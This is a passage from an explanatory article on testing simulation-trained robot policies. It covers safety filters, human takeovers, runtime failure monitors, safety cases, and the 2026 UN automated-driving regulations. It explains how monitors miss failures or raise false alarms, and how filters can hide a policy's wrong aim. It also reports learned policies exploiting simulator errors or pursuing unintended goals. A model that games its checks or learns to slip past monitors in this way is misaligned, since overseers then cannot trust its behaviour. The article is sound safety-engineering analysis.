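| Wider use | Rare events, wear, unfamiliar places | The record stays as good in each new place |

Testing a policy in a second simulator takes little effort and can expose problems before the policy runs on a robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) rehearses the move to hardware by training a race car on a simple model of steering and then switching to one with realistic tire friction. But if pedestrians walk on the building side in both simulators, a policy that has learned to follow the curb rather than avoid pedestrians will pass in both.

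Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which runs the robot's real electronics on simulated sensor data, mainly finds timing faults, such as command delays long enough to make a drone oscillate.

In shadow mode, a person drives the robot while software records what the policy would have done. The person keeps the robot in ordinary states, so the policy's errors never compound. Accidental cues also remain, so the driving policy that relied on the dashboard brake light would look perfect, because the human driver's braking would still turn the light on.

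Low speeds limit damage but also make weak brakes harder to notice. Suppose a robot should decelerate at 3 m/s² but manages only 1.5 m/s². When braking from 0.5 m/s, it travels 4 centimeters too far, which is easy to overlook, but from 2 m/s it travels 67 centimeters too far. The developer should raise the speed in small steps and measure the stopping distance at each.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

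According to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), by the US defense research agency DARPA, AI agents first fought one another in simulated F-16s in 2020, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, agents flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, with a safety pilot aboard. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA had planned a stage with subscale aircraft but skipped it, which saved a year or more. The agents' first opponents in the air were simulated, and so were the weapons. The team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results."

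Dogfights against a piloted F-16 followed in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports for the US Air Force that the team began with defensive maneuvers. It then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots could independently disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

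The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system for this pace, since engineers could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. The flights are good evidence that a team can test learned agents safely on a fast aircraft, but much weaker evidence of any one agent's reliability, because the software kept changing.

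The X-62A test flights leave open whether the AI flew as intended. A safety pilot who never disconnects the AI has seen nothing dangerous enough to stop, but may still have seen it fly in ways no pilot would have chosen. Officials declined to say how often the X-62A won and said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

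### Limits outside the learned policy

The simplest protection is a cap on speed or force in the motor controller, which applies whatever the policy commands. A more flexible one is a controller that looks for the closest permitted motion to the one the policy requested. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dex-One2Many*, used one on a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. The policy outputs the velocities v that it wants for the palm and fingertips. Ten times a second, the controller chooses joint velocities q̇ that

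minimize ‖v − Jq̇‖² + λ‖q̇‖²

subject to φ + ∇φ·q̇Δt ≥ ε and q̇_min ≤ q̇ ≤ q̇_max

J converts joint velocities into hand velocities, and λ penalizes fast joint motion. φ is the current distance between the hand and an obstacle such as the table, ∇φ describes how that distance changes as the joints move, and ε is the smallest distance allowed after the interval Δt. For example, if the hand is 20 millimeters above the table and must stay 5 millimeters clear, it can descend by at most 15 millimeters in the next tenth of a second. If the policy's command would lower the hand by 30 millimeters, the controller limits the descent to 15 but can still carry out the sideways part of the command.

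The policy sometimes drove the coupler that joins the hand to the arm into the table. This was harmless in simulation, which did not model the coupler coming loose, but on the real robot it disconnected the hand. Adding the table constraint prevented this failure without retraining. Lee and colleagues show the failure in an example but don't count how often it happened.

The policy had learned its task from one video of a person, but the software kept only relations such as a brush touching a toy. As in Demo2Skill, it left out the person's path and any care they took to keep their hand off the table, though the constraint restored that one precaution.

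A backup controller temporarily replaces the policy. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a version in which software repeatedly computes all the states the robot could reach in the next moments. If any of them is unsafe, a simpler controller takes over. This calculation depends on an accurate model of the robot. If the model overstates the robot's braking power, the backup controller will take over too late.

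Stopping isn't a safe fallback for a drone in the air or a delivery robot in the middle of a crossing. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), software used AI models to choose an emergency landing site for a real quadrotor among model buildings. It rejected roofs with a fire, construction work or parked vehicles, and the drone landed on a roof garden. This was a single demonstration, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position.

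Soft hardware can absorb errors that the software doesn't correct. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a policy in simulation with a rigid gripper and added a compliant one only on the real robot. With the table 6 millimeters higher than expected, the compliant gripper achieved a lift in 63.3 percent of attempts, compared with 36.7 percent for the rigid one, and safety stops fell from 53.3 to 16.7 percent. These percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper. If so, the evidence is stronger for the drop in safety stops than for the rise in lifts.

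### A wrong aim within the limits

None of these protections would stop a robot from opening the wrong drawer. The arm in the drawer study could pull the upper drawer slowly and gently, well clear of the table, and a compliant gripper wouldn't prevent it. A limit can enforce a constraint that somebody has written down and a sensor can measure, such as 1.2 meters of clearance from people, but it can't check whether the robot is at the right door.

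A filter can also make a policy with the wrong aim look like one that lacks skill. Suppose the delivery robot's policy tries to brush past people and a clearance filter blocks it each time. The robot hesitates, runs out of time and is recorded as stuck. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of learned drone flight, a filter that kept the drone away from remembered obstacles similarly turned some crashes into timeouts. The developer should therefore log each command before and after filtering. If the filter intervenes on every sidewalk with pedestrians, the policy probably never learned to keep its distance, even if nobody has been harmed.

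### Learning from takeovers

During supervised operation, each takeover is a new demonstration from a situation that the policy handled badly. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, used takeovers to repair simulator-trained policies for four furniture-assembly tasks. An operator watched the real arm and steered it with a SpaceMouse when it went wrong. A second network, the *residual policy*, then learned to predict the correction:

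action = a_base + g · a_correction

The gate g is 1 when the software predicts that the original policy will fail and 0 otherwise. With 17 to 100 corrected runs per task, the combined policy succeeded in an average of 81 percent of real trials, ranging from 45 percent for inserting a part to 100 percent for stabilizing one. Letting a person operate the gate raised the average only to 82 percent. Retraining the original policy on the corrections worked less well and tended to erase what it had learned in simulation.

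Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, found that copying corrections didn't help. Their imitation policy for stacking trays, inserting a marker and stacking cups succeeded in 12 of 36 real trials, and in 11 when they added copied corrections. They then used the corrections only to learn when to adjust the arm and in which directions, and used reinforcement learning to choose the adjustment itself. Success rose to 27 of 36. Their result may differ from that of Jiang and colleagues because they had only 8 to 10 corrected runs per task, but the tasks and base policies also differed.

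Copying demonstrations still has an advantage in preserving what the demonstrator intended. For example, it preserves a detour around a colleague's hand, which a reward for inserting markers would not account for. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes a compromise that uses each operator intervention both as a demonstration and to change the reward, so the robot learns from the operator's objection as well as the correction.

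Some methods could gradually remove a careful habit. In *SPARR* (2026), a robot learning assembly adds its own successful runs to the demonstrations if they are faster than the median so far. This is reasonable for fitting parts together, but near people it would favor runs that skip cautious pauses or detours. Other methods assume a particular cause of failure. *GeCo-SRT* (2026) uses human corrections to adjust how the robot processes its 3D sensor data and leaves the simulator-trained policy frozen. It is therefore a poor fit for a policy that sees the drawers correctly but has learned to choose the wrong one.

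### Practice on the real robot

A robot can also keep practicing on hardware through reinforcement learning. This often uses two networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. The study by As and colleagues covers more than 100 real training runs on an arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, and explains why practice can make a good policy worse.

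The critic learned its estimates in the simulator, so some are too high on the real robot. The actor shifts toward the overrated actions, which take the robot into states the critic knows even less about, and its estimates get worse. The researchers call this a downward spiral. Near the point where the critic would settle, they bound the resulting error in one actor update by

β · c · qᴹ · e

Here e is the critic's initial error, q is the largest fraction of that error that can remain after each critic update, and M is the number of critic updates before the actor changes. β is the actor's learning rate, and c measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the actor. If q is 0.9, at most 90 percent of the error remains after one critic update, and at most about 12 percent remains after 20.

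The remedy is to change the actor slowly. All three robots improved when the researchers updated it once per 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate, but none improved when both networks changed at every step. Keeping old data at first and gradually phasing it out also helped, as did running the unchanged policy for a few episodes before training, although the arm didn't need this last step. The arm learned to grasp almost perfectly in about ten minutes. People still had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

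Even a stable learning process optimizes whatever reward the developer supplies, so reward drift can change what the robot does, and habits that the reward ignores can fade. Trials of the old policy are also weaker evidence about the new one. After each round of learning, the developer should freeze the policy, measure it against the written constraints again and return to low-speed trials.

### Alarms for unfamiliar sensor data

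In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor, which check for unsuitable operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and signs of error inside the model. For a network that finds runways during landing, the first kind checks the aircraft's position and angle, the second checks the image's brightness and similar properties, and the third checks the network's internal activity. They warn that unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error, because a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

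Most detectors score each moment and sound an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware and sensor drift among the causes of such changes. Moving from simulated to real cameras is a larger change than either, so the developer should set the threshold using real runs.

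*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) added a failure detector to navigation policies cloned from real human driving and tested two of them on a four-legged robot. In 20 trials per policy for each type of failure, the detector caught every blacked-out camera and 18 of 20 obstacles that suddenly appeared close by. The robot then backed up, turned away or called for help, and it recovered from 17 of the 20 obstacles with one policy and 14 with the other.

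Automatic safeguards can miss less obvious problems. The software that decided when to correct the marker task recognized only 17 of 36 moments just before a person stepped in. In *Aero-VPA*, the fallback was not active in the last second before any of the 27 crashes that the researchers traced. Its uncertainty estimate compared several predictors that shared one image encoder, so if the encoder represented an unfamiliar image as a familiar one, the predictors could all agree on a wrong answer.

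False alarms can be just as bad. One detector in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) flagged about 60 percent of successful real runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard detector on a real arm with new objects, clutter and lighting. The detector scored 0.41 on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes and instructions raised its score to 0.54, still below the score for constant alarms. With another policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

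On a reliable robot, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 delivery trips go wrong, and the detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the good trips, it raises about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false. An operator who gets used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss the nine real ones.

A detector for unfamiliar data might flag pedestrians walking along the curb, if that arrangement never occurred in training. It would probably not flag a robot opening the wrong drawer, because the policies had also opened that drawer in simulation and the scene may look normal. Catching this error requires a separate check that compares the object the gripper is approaching with the one in the instruction.

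## Using simulation results in a safety case

Limits, takeovers and alarms reduce harm once a robot is running, but someone first has to decide whether it may run. Under new UN rules for self-driving vehicles, that decision depends largely on a safety case, and manufacturers may produce part of the evidence in simulation.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops in time when a person steps in front of it." *Evidence* is a measurement, test result or analysis. The *argument* is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

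A safety argument needs the closest reading when its evidence comes from a simulator. Suppose a simulated delivery robot stops in time in all of 10,000 runs. To conclude that the real robot will too, the argument must also establish that the real brakes are at least as strong, that the real camera detects people as early, and that real people step out no faster than simulated ones. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, which the simulator can't supply.

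Safety engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that splits a main goal into smaller ones until evidence can settle each. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) does this for SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car from camera images and follows written instructions. The main goals come from a hazard analysis. Two reusable patterns cover instructions, one for carrying out adequate instructions and one for rejecting others. The patterns are useful because they turn "the car does what people tell it" into a claim that needs evidence. The published case is partial, though, and its claims about the camera concern driving in the simulator.

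### A draft for the delivery robot

The main claim should specify the software, the machine and the conditions of use. For the delivery robot, it might read: "Version 7 of the policy, on the current robot, at up to 2 meters per second, in dry daylight on the sidewalks of one named district, poses no unreasonable risk to people and keeps the distances its demonstrators kept." Trips made with version 6 then count as evidence only if the safety case includes an argument that version 7 is no worse.

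| Supporting claim | What simulation can contribute | What real evidence must add |
|---|---|---|
| The written limits match what the demonstrators want | Distances kept in simulated demonstrations | The same people steering the real robot, and their answers when asked |
| The robot copes with every listed situation | Runs of every combination on the list | A random sample of those situations on hardware |
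| Version 7 is no worse than version 6 | Both versions in the same situations | A smaller set of paired trials |
| Injuries are rarer than a stated limit | Precise simulated rates of close passes | Street trips, staged encounters and incident counts |
| The cameras detect people early enough | Early warning of weak spots | Recordings in the district's own light |
| The policy aims at what the demonstrators meant | Situations where the intended rule and a likely accidental one require different actions | The same situations on hardware, with the aim labeled |
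| Situations nobody listed do little harm | A search for failures | Supervised operation, and tests of the limits outside the policy |

Before testing, the developer should also write down what result would defeat each claim. For example, the third claim might fail if version 7 went to the wrong door in any paired trial where version 6 went to the right one.

### Where simulation can carry a claim

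Simulation is most useful for covering known situations. Suppose six conditions, such as slope and parcel weight, have four settings each, giving 4,096 combinations. A simulator can run them all overnight, while a crew testing ten a day on real streets would need more than a year.

However, a set of tests covers only the conditions someone thought to list. The policy that learned to follow the curb could pass all 4,096 tests, because none of them varies where pedestrians walk. Adding the pedestrians' side of the sidewalk as a seventh condition with two settings would double the number of combinations to 8,192, and the tests that had seemed complete would cover only half of them.

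Simulation can also show regressions between versions. Suppose version 6 fails 200 of 10,000 simulated situations and version 7 fails 150. A situation-by-situation comparison shows that version 7 fixed 80 old failures and introduced 30 new ones. The net improvement of 50 has a standard error of about √110, or 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone should still watch the 30 new failures, because a version that fails less often overall can still have a new wrong aim, as happened in the drawer study.

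Applying the result to hardware requires assuming that the simulator's errors affect both versions about equally. That assumption is doubtful if version 7 has trained longer in the simulator and learned to exploit those errors, as the navigation policies that slid along walls did.

Comparing designs in simulation depends on a similar assumption. The drone policy that controlled each rotor beat the other two in an exact simulator but crashed in a changed one. Developers should therefore compare designs under several plausible simulator settings, then test the best two on hardware.

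The simulator can help estimate the absolute rates of common failures, but paired trials in simulation and on the real robot must establish an upper bound on how often the two disagree. Real-world evidence is also needed to show that the robot does what the demonstrators intended, because people may demonstrate less carefully in a simulator.

Even a simulator with perfect physics wouldn't be enough to establish the main claim of a safety case. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that agreement between simulation and reality is only part of the assessment. The conclusions also depend on the requirements, the choice of scenarios, the conditions left out, and the test oracle, the rule for deciding whether a run passes.

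### The UN rules and who applies them

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that both texts cover systems that perform the entire driving task within defined conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. Manufacturers must show that a system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver."

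R185 applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers. It does not cover sidewalk robots, drones or robot arms, but its treatment of simulation is still a useful model for them.

R185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Authorities there approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. R185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the likely date is the end of January 2027. The UN News report *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly a month after the June vote, but the formal notice is the better guide for R185.

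The EU regulates fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. In 2026, the European Commission amended it to add requirements for automated valet parking, as a step toward approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers.

The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that becomes binding in a country only when that country writes it into domestic law. Canada consulted the public in spring 2026 and still has to make its own rule. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

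The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In July, the road safety agency NHTSA began collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance, which is planned to include chapters on safety cases and testing. The comment period runs until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

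### What manufacturers must show about a simulator

Elliot London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, went through the draft rules in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. By his account, manufacturers must document:

- the simulation toolchain and the scope within which its results apply
- its limitations and assumptions
- the sources of uncertainty
- estimates of numerical error
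- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any discrepancy between simulation and reality
- a traceable chain from the simulation to the safety claim

The draft requires the simulator's quality to be proportionate to the risk but sets no minimum fidelity. London suspects that the drafters avoided a number because comparing toolchains is difficult. A manufacturer could therefore report that simulated stopping distances are 10 percent too short and explain why, and the assessor would have to judge whether the claim still holds.

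Keeping the validation data matters too, because nobody can recheck a comparison after the recordings are gone. In May 2026, experts noticed that the draft had left out agreed wording from a working paper, and they revised the text before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The working paper was an industry proposal to clarify how long manufacturers must keep simulation-validation data, as GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* shows.

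The EU's 2022 regulation bases its assessment of a simulator on five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the regulation a useful baseline but general and qualitative, and finds that all five frameworks it reviews are designed for single models, while real simulators combine many.

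The objection is serious for learned policies. Suppose a camera model and a brake model each pass validation, but the assembled simulator delivers images 100 milliseconds sooner than the real robot's electronics do. At 2 meters per second, the simulated robot starts braking 20 centimeters earlier than the real one. Only a comparison of the whole simulator with the whole robot would reveal the error.

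### Virtual, track and road tests

The new rules combine simulation, closed-track tests and driving on real roads. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

According to paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, manufacturers must describe how they find scenarios for normal driving, for critical situations that need prompt action, and for faults such as a failed sensor. They must also state the metrics and targets they use to judge coverage. Assessors then check whether the combined results from simulation, track and road are sufficient for the claims, including at and beyond the edge of the system's permitted conditions.

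The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes require coverage, but they don't rule out miles driven as evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, reads the regulation as ruling them out. A mileage record could still support a claim about an absolute rate, which coverage can't do.

Strong simulation results might make up for limited road testing when a safety case combines the two. An assessor should allow this only for claims that simulation can support. For example, running more simulated sunsets doesn't show how a real lens behaves in low sun.

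Approval authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would clarify that these tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. But a test run on the manufacturer's simulator is subject to that simulator's errors, so it is a weak check on sensors.

UN regulations 152, 157 and 171, which cover more limited automation, already accept virtual tests if physical tests validate them, according to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026). Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, even permits idealized perception in its virtual tests. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* rightly describes the resulting assessment as bounded, because a car that brakes well when given a pedestrian's exact position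 may still fail to detect a pedestrian.

### Monitoring in service, and systems that keep learning

After approval, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the permitted conditions, emergency maneuvers, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorized modifications among the reportable events, but a taxi that drives smoothly to the wrong address would cause none of these.

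Counts also need a denominator. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organization, asked NHTSA to require reporting of the miles driven with the system engaged, because five crashes in 10,000 miles warrant a different response from five in 10 million.

Events that come before harm can give an earlier signal. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. This supports recording close passes, although predicting which close pass will end in a crash is harder than distinguishing a crash from normal driving.

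The framework assumes that a vehicle's software will not keep learning on the road in ways that change how it drives. Sandhu and colleagues describe this assumption as a prohibition. A manufacturer can presumably still retrain a policy elsewhere and release the new version, since the rules provide for software updates. Under similar rules, a delivery robot could learn from operators' takeovers between software versions but couldn't use reinforcement learning while making deliveries.

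How much checking each new version needs is still unsettled. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI, covering data, training, testing and monitoring, so that not every model update would need re-approval. This would make the manufacturer's own comparisons between versions more important. Simulation works well for these comparisons, as long as the tests count wrong-aim failures separately.

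Other parts of the framework are also unfinished. The guidance document explains the rules without adding obligations, and the working party planned to put it to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The UK has found that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which one network handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators have trouble working out why such a system acted as it did, a problem most cloned policies share.

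### Aircraft, weapons and other products

Aviation authorities are similarly cautious about machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning excludes systems that continue to learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Both documents are guidance, not certification rules.

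The US Federal Aviation Administration has required direct evidence from real flights for at least some delivery drones. Its criteria for the Matternet M2, which it certified in 2022, required flight tests without a loss of control or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. Such flights can support a claim about absolute reliability, up to the limit set by the rule of three.

US military law is more explicit about simulation. For major weapon programs, an assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation doesn't count as operational testing. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires realistic testing and calls for engagements "consistent with commander and operator intentions." A system that can't meet that condition must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input.

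UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case and covers machines other than cars, so a delivery robot's developer could follow it. It specifies what the case must address but doesn't set a minimum level of performance. Robot arms come under a different standard, ISO 10218, the main one for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition includes limits on contact force and pressure when a robot works beside people, but meeting those limits doesn't show that the robot is pursuing the intended goal.

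### The dispute about rare cases

Supporters of simulation argue that a statistical safety case needs far more driving than most test fleets can do. RAND's figure is 275 million miles without a death, and a major software change can make earlier miles less relevant. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) reports that many people in industry, research and government want simulation to play a larger part. Simulators can run dangerous scenarios without endangering anyone, many at a time and faster than real time.

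Skeptics reply that developers validate simulators mostly on ordinary cases. Guidance from the University of York accepts simulation as significant evidence once its fidelity has been validated. But it considers simulation better at showing robustness to known hazards than to unknown ones, and concludes that some vehicle tests will always be necessary. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) raises broader doubts, calling research on testing fragmented and questioning what it tells us about the safety of existing systems.

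The main question is which situations a validation result covers. For example, a child might step out from between two parked vans in front of a robot. If the robot travels at 2 meters per second, reacts after 0.3 seconds and decelerates at 3 m/s², it needs about 1.27 meters to stop. Such an event is rare, but the developer can measure the robot's reaction delay, its braking and the speed of walking children on ordinary days. A simulator can then combine these in thousands of ways that nobody has seen.

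A child in a white coat could be standing in front of wet pavement and low sun. Ordinary recordings may not show what the camera would return in that scene, so a good match between simulation and recordings on dull afternoons is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate here. A learned policy may also react to an unfamiliar combination of conditions in a way that its reactions to the separate conditions don't predict. Even the scenario with the child between the vans therefore needs some staged trials with the real robot.

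UN guidelines on testing recommend that developers justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios used for validation. A justification is plausible for braking distance but much harder to give for camera images. The skeptics have the better argument about absolute injury rates, since more simulations can't reduce the uncertainty about how often simulation and reality disagree. That doesn't mean road testing is sufficient, though. If neither can support the claim, the developer has to narrow it, for instance by lowering the robot's speed or restricting the robot to streets where a person can supervise it.

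### Outcomes or intent

None of these road, aviation or product rules appears to require proof that a policy does what its demonstrators intended. The UN benchmark compares the system with a hypothetical competent and careful driver, not with the people whose driving it learned from. Consumer Reports objects that no one can assess compliance even with this benchmark until it has measurable criteria.

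Regulators have good reason not to defer to demonstrators. For example, the people who recorded simulated driving for Codevilla and colleagues ignored red lights. Rules about outcomes also cover some of what careful drivers do without being told, such as making way for emergency vehicles and not disrupting traffic unreasonably.

But outcome rules protect only what somebody has written into them. In 2026, Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN definition of "other road users." Experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviors in as much detail as pedestrian behaviors, and some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further. Most human drivers would brake for a dog even without a rule requiring it, and a policy might or might not learn this from recordings of their driving.

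The Pentagon's directive comes closest to a rule about intent, but it refers to the intentions of the people commanding a weapon, who can state them beforehand. Demonstrators' unstated wishes are harder to test against because someone first has to find out what they were.

A developer can still add such a claim voluntarily. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that the robot keeps at least the clearance that demonstrators kept in 95 percent of encounters, as measured by a laser scanner on the street. The case should include the demonstrators' own measurements, the robot's logs and the share of encounters that fell short. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case can become a documentation exercise. An outside assessor should therefore be able to recompute the clearance from the raw logs and ask some of the demonstrators whether the limit is what they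 wanted.
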